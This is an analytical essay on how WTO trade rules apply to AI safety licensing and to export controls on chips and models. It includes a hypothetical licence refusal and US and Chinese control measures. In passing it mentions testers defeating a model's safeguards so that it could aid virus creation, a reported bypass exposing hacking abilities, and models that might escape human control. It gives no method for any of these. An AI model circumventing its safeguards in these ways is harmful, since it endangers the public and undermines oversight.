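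Under President Trump, the United States has returned to seeking source code protections in at least one bilateral deal. In a trade agreement signed in October 2025, Malaysia promised not to require American companies to provide access to source code as a condition of doing business there.

The USMCA's future is less certain because the United States declined to renew it on 1 July 2026 (Brookings, *USMCA fails to renew—but it's not over yet*, 2026). But it remains in force until 2036, subject to yearly reviews (Mendoza, *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*, 2026). As of 18 October, the ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026) had found no legally effective change to the agreement's digital trade rules. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Review* says technology companies are pressing for stronger rules on source code, though this is an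 opponent's account.

The 2026 Agreement on Electronic Commerce repeats the Reference Paper's telecommunications principles, but it has no source-code clause because WTO negotiators did not agree on one. It also omits the proposed rules on data flows and the location of computing facilities. The agreement therefore has no source-code rule to stop a member government from requiring developers to show inspectors their training code. A CPTPP member that joined would still have to respect the CPTPP's source-code clause when dealing with companies from other CPTPP countries.

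## Would a safety restriction on a frontier model break these rules, and could it be defended?

Suppose a country has opened computer services to foreign suppliers without limits, and that models offered through an interface count as computer services. Its parliament then requires a licence to offer the public any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A licensing office tests each model for dangerous abilities. It has licensed two models, both domestic, when a foreign developer applies. The testers get around the new model's safeguards within a day and conclude that it could then help an untrained person spread a deadly virus. The office refuses the licence, and the developer's home government files a complaint at the WTO.

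The home government first has to show that the refusal breaks a rule. If it does, the licensing country can still invoke the general exceptions in Article XIV of the GATS. The closest precedent for both stages is US – Gambling, Antigua's challenge to American restrictions on online gambling. The Appellate Body treated a ban as a quota of zero and accepted the reasons for it, but still found against the United States (WTO, *United States*, 2005).

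### Is a refusal a quota of zero?

Article XVI bars a government that has promised full market access from limiting the number of suppliers or the quantity of a service. The American laws mentioned no numbers. The Wire Act, for example, made it a crime for a betting business to take bets by wire across state or national borders. The United States argued that a law without numbers couldn't be a numerical quota.

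The Appellate Body disagreed, reasoning that zero is a quantity. A government that wanted to keep a complete ban would have left the sector out of its schedule. The panel had also found that a commitment covers every service in a sector, and the United States did not effectively challenge this on appeal. So the licensing country couldn't justify a ban on the most powerful models on the grounds that it admits all the others.

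A law banning every model above the threshold would therefore almost certainly break the market access commitment. A licence is harder to judge, because the office will approve any number of models that pass. The office refused this model because of its capabilities, and would have done so even if there were no other suppliers. The home government would reply that the permitted number of suppliers of this model is zero. The Appellate Body expressly declined to draw a general line between quantitative and qualitative measures, so both arguments remain open.

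Many trade lawyers think the ruling already went too far. Irwin and Weiler (2008), in *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, point out that a similar measure on goods would have come under the national treatment rule. Regan (2007) argues in *A Gambling Paradox* that a ban applying equally to domestic and foreign suppliers is not a quota. The Appellate Body's reasoning is also hard to limit. If a rule that excludes all ten suppliers in a market is a quota of zero, a safety standard that excludes seven of them starts to look like a quota of three. *United States*, a comment on the case for an American Law Institute project, warned that such a broad reading could make governments very reluctant to promise market access in future.

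The better view is that a genuine licence is not a quota, because an applicant can do something about a refusal. But a rule called a licence can still amount to a ban. Chander, in *Artificial Intelligence and Trade*, imagines a country that forbids unlicensed medical diagnosis and has no procedure for licensing an AI, so AI diagnosis is in effect banned. A frontier licence would have the same problem if developers had to prove that their models could never cause harm. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), an advocacy think tank critical of regulation, already uses this argument against a draft European cybersecurity scheme, contending that its local-presence requirements effectively set zero quotas for foreign suppliers.

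The treaty may leave more room for limits on compute itself. Under a footnote to Article XVI, the rule against limiting output does not cover limits on a service's inputs. A country that capped the computing power available for training could argue that compute is an input. That argument wouldn't help the licensing country, which uses compute only to decide who needs a licence and forbids the sale of the finished service.

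### Are a licensed model and a refused one "like" services?

The home government would also point to the two domestic licences and claim a breach of national treatment. It would have to show that the foreign model is "like" the domestic ones and that the country treats it less favourably.

In a dispute about Argentina's financial rules, the Appellate Body held that the comparison is meant to show whether the services compete. The licensed and refused models probably do, since both write code and answer the same everyday questions. Officials learn more about a model by testing it, but testing alone doesn't make it a different service, because customers get the same answers as before.

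Shang and Du, in *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies*, suggest that AI products which threaten fundamental rights or national security may not be "like" those that don't, because consumers' habits and preferences differ between the two. This argument could work where the customer bears the risk, since a hospital might refuse to consider an untested diagnostic model. It works less well for the virus, because the danger falls mostly on strangers and a customer who wants help with a tax return has little reason to care about it.

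The licensing country also can't easily rely on its regulatory aims at this stage. Soprana (2022), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, notes that in a dispute over bananas the Appellate Body rejected regulatory concerns as a test of likeness, although some scholars think regulation should count. The gambling panel never decided Antigua's national treatment claim, so that case doesn't help here.

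The country can more easily defend how it treats the models. If the domestic models passed the same tests, the foreign developer had the same chance as everyone else. The compute threshold may be harder to defend. Chander warns that governments can use size thresholds to burden foreign companies when local ones are likely to remain below them. A third domestic company could train a smaller model with the same dangerous ability and need no licence. The law would formally apply to everyone, but only foreign companies and the largest domestic ones would have to prove that their models are safe.

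There can be good reasons to give a foreign model extra tests. Volvo's system for detecting large animals initially failed to recognise kangaroos because of the way they jump, and a model may miss threats written in a language that was rare in its training data. The office should then require local tests of any model with that weakness, foreign or domestic.

The most-favoured-nation rule also bars the office from refusing a model because of its developer's nationality. The office may accept safety tests from a foreign institute it trusts, but Article VII of the GATS requires it to give other countries an adequate opportunity to show that their tests deserve the same recognition.

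### The rules on licensing

Article VI, on domestic regulation, deals with licences directly. A government that has opened a sector must administer its general rules reasonably, objectively and impartially. Antigua claimed that the American laws broke Article VI too, but failed to prove it.

Paragraph 5 sets a stricter test for licensing requirements that undermine a commitment. Such requirements must rest on objective and transparent criteria and be no more burdensome than necessary to ensure the quality of the service. A licensing procedure must not itself restrict supply. To win, the complaining government would have to show that the licence fails this test and that nobody could reasonably have expected such a requirement when the country imposing it made its commitment.

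If the commitment was made in the 1990s, the home government has a good argument that the licence was unexpected. Soprana thinks it is unclear how much negotiators knew about advances in AI at the time. A country that opened its computer services today would be in a stronger position, because an AI safety rule could hardly surprise its trading partners.

The meaning of "quality of the service" is less clear. Standards for services often include health and safety requirements, which supports a broad reading. If quality includes not helping customers kill people, the office can defend a proportionate test under Article VI itself. The country would need an exception if quality means only how well the model serves its paying customer, because a test for virus-making is unrelated to that and so goes beyond what quality requires.

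International standards help a country defend a regulation on services less than they help it defend one on goods. A panel must take account of the standards the country applies, but following one does not create a presumption that the regulation is necessary.

The office must also decide what happens when a licensed model changes. *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제* (고, 2026), by a Korean trade official, argues that Europe's assessment procedures for AI strain trade rules designed for static, tangible goods. A developer may update its model every few weeks, and if each minor update meant another six months of testing, the procedure could restrict supply even though the original test was reasonable.

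### Does the aim fit an exception?

A careful government would expect to lose on at least one of these rules and prepare a defence under Article XIV. It must show that its measure serves one of the aims listed in that article and, for the aims relevant here, that the measure is necessary. It must then satisfy the article's opening clause, which forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination and disguised restrictions on trade.

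The exception for measures to protect human life or health most obviously fits the virus. According to Soprana, no GATS dispute had tested it by September 2021, but panels would probably follow rulings on the similar exception for goods. Article XIV also covers measures needed to enforce other laws, including safety laws, that are consistent with the GATS.

The country could also invoke public order, which the gambling panel defined as the preservation of society's fundamental interests. A footnote allows governments to use this ground only against "a genuine and sufficiently serious threat". Public morals is a broader category. Shang and Du describe the test from a dispute over European restrictions on seal products, in which the panel asked whether the moral concern existed in that society and whether it belonged to public morals as the society understood them. Parliamentary debates and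 existing laws can help prove both.

In US – Gambling, the United States cited money laundering, fraud, organised crime and harm to children and compulsive gamblers. The Appellate Body accepted that these concerns fell within public morals or public order. Preventing an engineered epidemic should be easier to fit within the exceptions in Article XIV. A licence meant to slow job losses would be much harder to defend, because none of those exceptions is for protecting employment.

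### Is the refusal necessary?

Under the necessity test, a panel asks whether a less trade-restrictive measure was reasonably available to reach the same aim. It considers how important the aim is and how much the measure contributes to it and restricts trade, then compares the measure with the alternatives. A "necessary" measure must be much closer to indispensable than to merely helpful.

The licensing country must first present enough evidence that the refusal is necessary, but it doesn't have to disprove every conceivable alternative. The home government can then propose specific alternatives, and the licensing country must explain why they wouldn't work. An alternative does not count if it is merely theoretical, prohibitively expensive or technically very difficult, or if it would provide less protection than the licensing country wants.

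In US – Gambling, the panel faulted the United States for declining Antigua's invitation to negotiate. The Appellate Body reversed this because negotiations have an uncertain outcome and so cannot be compared with a ban. Antigua had not identified any other workable alternative, so the United States won on necessity. Specific evidence about remote gambling, including the speed and volume of transactions and the anonymity of customers, also helped the United States.

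A government acting for an AI developer would probably propose more alternatives, which might include filters on questions about viruses, identity checks for users or removing dangerous biology from the training data. In a similar example from Chander, a government challenging a ban on automated insurance coverage decisions could point to Germany, which allows them but requires human review of negative ones. The licensing office needs a specific answer to each proposal. It can reject the existing filter because its testers defeated it in a day, but if the developer offers a better one, the office should test it before refusing again.

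The home government could also argue that the refusal does little to prevent attacks. If anyone can already download a different model with the same dangerous ability, refusing this licence barely slows an attacker, who could live abroad anyway. This may be the hardest objection for a country acting alone to answer. The gambling panel found only that the American laws "must contribute, at least to some extent", without requiring them to solve the whole problem, and the Appellate Body upheld that finding. The country's defence would still be much stronger if it also restricted the downloadable model, or could show that this model was significantly less useful to an attacker.

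### What proof would a panel want for a harm that has not happened?

The case law supports two different answers. The more permissive one comes from the dispute over France's asbestos ban. As Soprana reports, the Appellate Body held that each government may choose its own level of health protection. The government does not have to quantify the risk, and it may rely on a minority scientific opinion. A panel need not decide which side has more of the evidence.

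On that approach, the licensing country could decide to accept almost no added risk of an engineered epidemic. The home government couldn't object that a one-in-ten-thousand chance is tolerable, because the licensing country is entitled to disagree. The WTO's Appellate Body took the same view of protection levels in the gambling case.

But US – Gambling also supports a stricter answer. The Appellate Body called necessity an objective standard and said that panels are not bound by a government's own description of its measure. The panel had rejected one American argument because the United States lacked "concrete evidence" for its plausible claim that remote gambling was particularly vulnerable to organised crime. However, the Appellate Body did not require a separate finding that the threat was genuine and sufficiently serious, so the footnote on public order may be less demanding in practice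 than it looks.

The two answers are mostly compatible. A government may choose how much risk to accept, but it must first show that a risk exists. This was easier for asbestos, which had been killing people for decades. There is no similar record of epidemics started with the help of a chatbot, and a government that waits for one will have failed to prevent the harm the licence was meant to prevent.

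A panel would therefore have to judge indirect evidence. The office might ask one group of volunteers to plan harmless laboratory work with the model and another to plan it with only a search engine, then compare their results. Specialists could judge whether the same help would matter for a dangerous virus. Neither step can establish the probability of an attack, but together they could show that the model removes a real obstacle to one. An unsupported statement that advanced AI might be catastrophic would be much weaker evidence, even if many scientists agreed with it.

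Commentators disagree about how far the panel should then weigh this risk against the loss of trade. The American Law Institute comment identifies an apparent contradiction in the approach to necessity after an earlier dispute about Korean beef. Regan calls cost-benefit balancing under these exceptions a myth. If a country may choose its level of protection, an alternative either reaches that level or doesn't, and it is hard to see what is left to balance. Panels still list trade restrictiveness as a factor, so a government would be unwise to ignore it.

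The panel would also need outside scientific experts, because evaluating laboratory studies of a frontier model without them would be reckless. The panel in the Mexican telephone case declined to consult outside experts on pricing, but it could still decide fairly easily.

### How a horse-racing law sank the American defence

The Appellate Body accepted that the betting laws were necessary, then turned to the opening clause of Article XIV. The United States argued that its laws did not discriminate, because they applied equally to American and foreign companies.

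Antigua had two replies. First, it named four American companies that had taken remote bets without being convicted, while an Antiguan operator had been prosecuted and found guilty. The panel found this evidence inconclusive but still counted it against the United States. The Appellate Body reversed that finding because five cases are too few to show a pattern, and prosecutors may have ordinary reasons for not charging a company.

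Antigua also pointed to the Interstate Horseracing Act, which appeared to let American companies accept certain bets on horse races by telephone or online where the states involved allowed it. The United States answered that a civil statute could not repeal the criminal ones without saying so. The panel was not persuaded, and the Appellate Body let the panel's conclusion stand without deciding whether the Act permitted such bets. The United States lost because it had not shown that the bans applied to both domestic and foreign companies despite the Act.

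Laws on AI could easily contain similar exemptions. The licensing country might exempt models that were already on sale when the law took effect, and these might all be domestic. It might exempt a university model, then let a local company sell access to it. The lawyers who drafted the licence may not know about an exemption if it is in a separate law, as it was with the Horseracing Act, which wasn't one of the laws Antigua challenged.

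An exemption does not necessarily defeat the defence, because the opening clause forbids only arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination. The United States could have argued that any difference in treatment was justified, but it did not. Our licensing country could defend an exemption for a small university model used by fifty vetted researchers, provided that foreign researchers could obtain the same exemption. It would struggle to justify letting a domestic company sell a model that failed the virus test.

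### What scholars have found about Europe's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which took effect in August 2024, bans some uses of AI outright, including manipulating vulnerable groups and social scoring, which rates people by their behaviour. In *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, Soprana (2024) finds "potential for conflict" between these bans and both the GATS and the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, because the bans may restrict market access and discriminate between like AI-powered goods and services.

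The market access problem is serious. Under the reasoning in the gambling case, if the European Union has opened the relevant sector without limits, prohibiting a particular AI service is a quota of zero on part of that sector. Discrimination is less certain, because it depends on whether the prohibited service is "like" a permitted one. Even if a prohibition breaks either rule, the EU could still defend it under the exceptions. Fang, in *The Legality of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act under GATS Rules*, similarly concludes that the Act's prohibitions may conflict with the GATS but could be excused in specific circumstances.

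Soprana's earlier thesis, which used the 2021 draft of the act, shows that whether a requirement breaches the GATS can depend on a state's old schedule of commitments. One example is an AI system that assesses school pupils from abroad. Most EU states had fully opened cross-border secondary education, but Cyprus, Finland, Malta and Sweden had made no commitment. The same European requirement could therefore breach Italy's commitments but not Finland's. The thesis also notes that the GATS does not cover services supplied in the exercise of governmental authority, so the draft's restrictions on live facial recognition by the police fell outside it.

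These studies support the view that an AI safety law can breach the GATS and still be defensible. But they are an imperfect guide to frontier licences, because a government can ban social scoring without restricting other uses of AI. Refusing to license a general-purpose model also blocks its use for homework, programming and medical research. This restricts more trade, and a complainant can more easily propose a narrower rule.

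Shang and Du describe WTO law as both a "sword" against AI policies and a "shield" for them. By "sword" they mean the WTO's subsidy agreement. They argue that a government may be granting a subsidy when it gives its AI companies privileged access to public data, and that other countries could respond with duties on robots or vehicles that benefited from the subsidy.

Shang and Du's defence is mainly for governments that restrict trade in response to another country's use of AI, such as surveillance of a minority. They think the public morals exception could justify many of these restrictions. The exception probably could cover the restrictions' aims, but their conclusion assumes that the government also satisfies the necessity test and the opening clause. Those requirements are harder to meet, and the United States failed to satisfy the opening clause even though its aim was sympathetic.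 They also rely on the security exceptions, which have different requirements.

### Making the licence defensible

The licensing office can make its restrictions much easier to defend before anyone complains. It should use the compute threshold only to decide which models to test, and base every refusal on the test results. It also needs the power to test models below the threshold when there is evidence of danger. That power would answer the charge that the threshold protects domestic companies, and it would also improve safety, since developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less compute.

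Before refusing a licence, the office should ask the developer to propose safeguards, test the serious proposals and record why they failed. A refusal should allow the developer to apply again with a safer version. The office could also offer a limited licence, for example for business customers whose identities it can check. If the office later has to defend a complete refusal, it can show a panel that it considered less restrictive options.

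The government should state in advance the level of risk it will accept, and apply the same level to domestic models. It should also search its other laws for exemptions, which might be in a research funding act or a defence procurement rule. Keeping a record of all decisions, including decisions not to enforce the law, would help it answer accusations of selective treatment.

Transparency is harder, because the office can publish its criteria and general methods, but publishing the exact questions that produced dangerous answers would help the people it is trying to stop. Article III *bis* of the GATS allows a government to withhold confidential information if disclosing it would be contrary to the public interest. The government still has to prove its case, which it could do by giving the developer a confidential account of the failed tests and letting independent specialists with security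 clearance repeat them.

If the defence fails, the country can change the licence, or withdraw part of its commitment on computer services and compensate its trading partners. The gambling dispute continued long after the 2005 ruling, through a compliance proceeding, an arbitration over retaliation and finally the GATS procedure for modifying commitments (Jean Monnet Program, 2025). A country that is still negotiating its schedule can more easily write the licensing requirement into its commitment on computer services from the start.

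## Do the security exceptions cover export controls on chips and models?

In 2026 the United States and China both moved to restrict exports of AI models, having already restricted exports of chips or the materials for making them. A government needs a security exception only if its export control would otherwise break a trade rule, and that depends heavily on whether the export is a good or a service.

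### Why chip controls are easier to challenge than model controls

Article XI of the GATT forbids governments from using bans, quotas or licences to limit imports or exports of any product. Governments may tax exports, or restrict them temporarily to relieve a critical shortage of food or another essential product. In 1988 a GATT panel found that Japan had breached Article XI by pressing its chipmakers not to sell abroad below cost. In 2014 the United States, the European Union and Japan won a case against China's export quotas on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, and China dropped the quotas the following year.

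The GATS has no equivalent rule. Its market access and national treatment commitments protect foreign services and suppliers. When a bank in Nairobi uses an American model, the service and the supplier are both American, so the relevant commitments are Kenya's. If the US government orders the developer to cut the bank off, it breaks no market access commitment, because it never committed to allow exports of American services. Most-favoured-nation treatment doesn't help the bank much either, since it protects other WTO members' suppliers and the bank is a customer.

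| What the government stops | Main trade rule | Does the government need an exception? |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping chips abroad | GATT Article XI | Yes |
| Sending model weights abroad | GATT Article XI, if weights are goods | Disputed |
| Renting compute to foreign customers | GATS | Rarely |
| Serving a model to foreign users through an interface | GATS | Rarely |

A government therefore needs a defence at the WTO if it stops a foreign company from buying a chip, but it usually does not need one if it stops the same company from renting time on that chip. If an exporting country argues that model weights are goods so that it can challenge import bans, Article XI would also apply to its own export controls on weights.

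The panel in the Mexican telephone case treated a service as an import when its critics considered it an export, but that reading wouldn't help the bank in Nairobi, which only buys access to a model and supplies nothing to anyone in the United States.

### What a government may judge for itself

Article XXI of the GATT allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", provided that the action falls into one of three categories:

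- It relates to fissionable materials, such as uranium, or to their sources.
- It relates to trade in arms, or to trade in other goods for the direct or indirect purpose of supplying a military establishment.
- The government takes it in time of war or another emergency in international relations.

Members may also withhold information for security reasons and carry out their duties under the United Nations Charter to maintain international peace. Article XIV *bis* of the GATS is nearly identical, except that its military category covers services that provision a military establishment, and governments are supposed to inform the WTO's services council when they use the article. *Security exceptions under the GATS* (Hrynkiv and Delimatsis, 2020) calls it a broad carve-out. No panel appears to have interpreted it. *Security Exception in WTO Law* describes a dispute in which Qatar brought claims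 under the GATS and other treaties when the United Arab Emirates tried to isolate it economically. The Emirates pleaded security, but the two governments reconciled before a panel could rule.

Governments have long disagreed about the words "which it considers". If those words apply to the whole clause, a government can declare an emergency and no panel may contradict it. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained about American export licences that discriminated against Eastern Europe. The United States answered that it was controlling goods of military use, and the GATT's members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024) covers this and later episodes and concludes that governments' practice does not make the article entirely self-judging, although the 1949 vote looks like deference.

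No panel ruled on whether it could review a member's security claim until Russia – Traffic in Transit in 2019. After Ukraine turned towards the European Union in 2014, Russia stopped Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan unless they went through Belarus under seal, and it banned some goods from crossing at all. Russia argued that the panel had nothing further to decide once it had invoked its security, and it did not argue that the restrictions complied with the transit rules. The United States, a third party in the case, agreed that the panel could not judge the matter.

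The panel disagreed, reasoning that the three categories would limit nothing if each government could decide for itself whether it met them (report excerpted in Weiler, Arato and colleagues, *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, 2025). A panel must therefore establish as a fact that an emergency existed and that the government acted during it. An emergency means armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political and economic disputes don't count. The negotiating history supported the panel's reading. In 1947 an American delegate had explained that an exception for anything related to security would "permit anything under the sun".

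A government still decides whether its measure is necessary and, mostly, what its essential security interests are. But it must make these decisions in good faith, and the measure must be a plausible way to protect those interests. The less the situation resembles war, the more precisely the government has to explain what it is protecting. Russia won its case because its relations with Ukraine easily met the test.

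The plausibility test is easy to meet, but some measures fail it. In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's rupture with Qatar could explain measures that kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, but not Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a channel that was pirating the broadcaster's sports coverage.

The United States then lost twice in December 2022. In 2018 it had put tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, citing the threat that global overproduction posed to its metal industry. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey complained, and the panels found no war or emergency that would justify the tariffs. A separate panel considered an American rule that goods from Hong Kong be marked "China", introduced in response to Beijing's crackdown there. It held that an emergency requires a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations, and the United States was still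 trading and cooperating with Hong Kong.

The United States rejected the rulings and kept the tariffs. It holds that panels cannot review a government's judgement about its own security, and it has since made this a sticking point in negotiations to repair the WTO's dispute system, according to *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*. The American reading has some support in the text, which defers to governments more explicitly than the general exceptions do. But that reading makes the three categories redundant, so the panels' reading seems better.

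### China's complaint about chips

China filed its complaint against American chip controls (DS615) on 12 December 2022, within days of the ruling on metals. Two months earlier, the United States had restricted sales to China of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment. According to USTR, the complaint also covers related services and technologies. Kanth (2022) reported in *Trade* that China called the controls protectionist and accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security. A USTR spokesperson replied that the WTO was "not the appropriate forum" for such issues (PC Gamer, *China petitions WTO as more countries promise semiconductor sanctions*). Taiwan, whose companies earned 26 per cent of the world's semiconductor revenue in 2021, joined the consultations, according to the Taipei Times (2023).

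Kanth thought the dispute might take three or four years. Almost four years later it appears not to have moved beyond consultations.

If a panel hears the case, China should have little trouble showing a breach of Article XI, which names export licences. The United States would then have to show that its controls fit one of the three categories. The emergency category looks hard to meet because relations with China, though tense, are not close to breaking down by the standard in the Hong Kong case. In September 2026 the two countries set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

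Military supply is the more promising category, because the same chips can train a shopping assistant or help design a missile. China would point out that most buyers are civilian companies, so most of the trade doesn't supply an army. The United States could answer that it considers a general restriction necessary because it can't tell which chips will end up in military hands. The exception lets each government judge necessity for itself, so this is a good argument, and certainly a better one than the argument about steel.

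The security argument is weaker if the government appears willing to allow exports it calls dangerous in return for money. In August 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. The government could say that these were less capable chips, but a panel testing good faith would still want to know why the payment made the security risk acceptable.

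### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, requiring a licence before any foreign person could use two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

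The government acted after an American company reported a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users access to dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic said the method exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). On 26 June the department let selected partners use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls four days later, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

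The order's basis in American law was uncertain. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes three earlier opinions in which the Commerce Department said that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. The department might reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers.

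The order was easier to defend at the WTO, because cutting off foreign customers seldom breaches the GATS. Its treatment of foreign companies operating inside the United States was harder to defend. The definition of a foreign person includes companies not incorporated in the country, so a foreign bank's New York branch could have lost a model that its American competitors kept. If the United States had promised national treatment for the branch's services, the bank's home government would then have had a reasonable complaint, but in practice the American competitors lost the model too.

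A defence under Article XIV *bis* would have been harder than the one for chips. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to users everywhere. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it. The United States had no emergency in its relations with Canada, and it would be odd to describe legal software as provisioning an army. The government could perhaps argue that hostile agencies would gain access through accounts in friendly countries.

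A WTO case could not have helped these users in time, because a government that receives a complaint has 30 days to begin consultations, and the United States lifted the controls after 18 days.

The June order also made later requests harder to refuse. OpenAI, another American developer, initially limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result de facto licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. In mid-October the government still had not published the framework for these releases (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), so outsiders didn't know which models it covered. The GATS duty to publish general rules may apply here, though a government can withhold details for security reasons.

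### China's draft of October 2026

China published its own draft controls on 16 October, covering 23 AI technologies. They would apply to deploying a controlled model abroad, but not to foreigners using it through an interface, website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The draft would ban some exports outright, including models trained on sensitive national data and AI agents built for national defence, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

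China has therefore not restricted the kind of access that the United States cut off in June. Chinese developers can keep selling to foreigners while the government monitors where the models themselves go. But controlling the models exposes China to more risk at the WTO, because if weights are goods, Article XI forbids requiring a licence to export them.

The ban on exporting defence agents would fit the military category easily, but the commerce ministry's other aim, preventing the misuse of systems that write malicious software on their own, would not. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that China says the revision is not directed at any particular country. That statement helps China against a charge of discrimination, but it makes an emergency in international relations harder to plead, because such an emergency normally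 involves a specific party.

In June, China's ambassador to the WTO, Li Yongjie, had listed unilateral export controls among the threats to the supply of AI hardware (Jiao, 2026, *世贸组织研讨会聚焦信息技术协定支持人工智能发展*). A government that uses such controls has less reason to want a panel to interpret the security exceptions narrowly. The ministry set a deadline of 15 November for public comments on the draft, with final rules to follow. Until then, exporters must register certain transfers.

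### How telecommunications commitments fared against security

Telecommunications is a good test of how much weight a binding commitment carries against a security objection, because many governments had opened the sector before they began to worry about Chinese suppliers.

In November 1997, a few months before the telecommunications agreement took effect, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules that presumed carriers from WTO members should be allowed into the American market, but it reserved the right to consider national security, law enforcement, foreign policy and trade concerns in each case. In 2019 it refused a licence to China Mobile's American subsidiary. In 2021 it revoked the authority of China Telecom's subsidiary, which had operated in the country for nearly twenty years, and a few months later it did the same to China Unicom's. The FCC reasoned that the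 Chinese government could make these carriers spy on American traffic or disrupt it.

These decisions excluded carriers because of their ownership, even though the United States had promised to open the market. The Reference Paper did little to help the carriers. It required the FCC to publish its criteria and give reasons for a refusal, and the FCC gave lengthy reasons.

Other governments restricted equipment. Australia barred the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE from its 5G mobile networks in 2018, and Britain and Sweden followed in 2020. Equipment is a good, so the GATT matters more than the telecommunications commitments. China objected in the WTO's goods council in 2019, calling Australia's ban discriminatory, but never took the matter to a panel. Huawei later brought a claim against Sweden under an investment treaty.

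China might well have won, because its relations with Australia in 2018 were nowhere near breaking down, and a public mobile network is not a military establishment, even if soldiers use it. China's reasons for holding back are unclear. One may be that the WTO has had no working Appellate Body since the end of 2019, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing. China may also have wanted to keep the exception broad for its own use. As a third party in the Russian case, it accepted that the panel could review Russia's defence, but it urged "extreme caution" and spoke of each member's "sole discretion" over its security interests.

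Security concerns did not end the telecommunications agreement, since carriers from most other countries kept their access. But governments kept their commitments only where they broadly trusted each other. That is discouraging for AI, because the two leading powers, the United States and China, lack that trust.

### A danger that every state shares

Export controls on AI may also serve an aim that every government has, such as preventing an engineered epidemic or keeping humans in control of advanced systems. The security exceptions refer to a member's own essential security interests, but a shared aim could still qualify. The panel in the Russian case understood those interests to include protecting a country's population from external threats, and a virus that would kill people everywhere would threaten the exporting country's population too.

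The three categories are the main obstacle. A model that could help an amateur make a virus falls outside the first two, because it is not fissionable material and the amateur is not a military establishment. The third requires the government to act during an emergency. An epidemic in progress might perhaps count as general instability engulfing a state, but a safety rule is meant to work before an epidemic starts. A government could try to argue that the AI race is itself an emergency, but the same reasoning would cover almost any fast-moving technology.

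The exception for duties under the United Nations Charter offers a better route, because it is the only one written for a common purpose. In 2004 the Security Council's Resolution 1540 required all states to control exports of materials and technology that could help produce nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A government could list the weights of a model with dangerous biological abilities as such technology, and defend its export licences as carrying out the resolution. This defence wouldn't cover models that are dangerous because of their hacking skills or because they might escape human control. The Council could adopt a new resolution for those, but the United States and China could each veto it.

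Even where the security exceptions apply, they are poorly suited to a shared safety rule. They don't contain the general exceptions' ban on arbitrary discrimination, so a government could block exports of a model to one country and allow them to another that was no safer. They also let a government keep its reasons secret, including the test results behind each refusal, which governments that had agreed on a common safety standard would want to see.

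## What would the telecommunications principles say if they were rewritten for AI?

The security exceptions can excuse a government from its trade duties, but they do not set a common standard. A standard for AI would need its own text, and the Reference Paper's six principles are a natural starting point. The right-hand column below is an illustrative draft for testing the idea, and no government has proposed it.

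| Telecommunications principle | A possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| Competitive safeguards | Governments shall prevent major suppliers of compute or frontier models from using their position to weaken competitors. |
| Interconnection | Governments shall ensure that major suppliers rent out compute and sell the use of their models on reasonable, non-discriminatory terms. |
| Universal service | Each government may decide what AI services everyone should be able to use, provided that it pursues this goal openly, neutrally and without unnecessary burdens. |
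| Licensing criteria | A government that requires approval for a model or data centre shall publish its criteria and usual timetable, and give rejected applicants its reasons on request. |
| Independent regulators | The body that approves or inspects models shall be separate from developers and compute suppliers, answer to none of them, and treat them impartially. |
| Scarce resources | Governments shall allocate any compute they control through objective, timely, transparent and non-discriminatory procedures. |

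The term "major supplier" would keep its telecommunications meaning.

### Approving models and supervising developers

The licensing principle needs very little rewriting. Like a carrier waiting for a licence, a developer waiting for permission to release a model needs to know the criteria, when to expect a decision and the reasons for any refusal. The original text even suits dangerous models fairly well, because the government must give its reasons only to the applicant and need not publish the details of a failed test.

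The original wording applies only "where a licence is required", so it might not cover the formally voluntary American framework under which OpenAI limited GPT-5.6. An AI version should cover any approval that a developer cannot in practice do without.

The principle on independent regulators also carries over to AI. The EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, would probably meet it. The office is part of the European Commission, which owns no frontier developer. It answers to the Commission's political leadership, which the Reference Paper allows. A foreign developer might still question the office's impartiality, because the Commission also helps fund computing centres for European AI companies.

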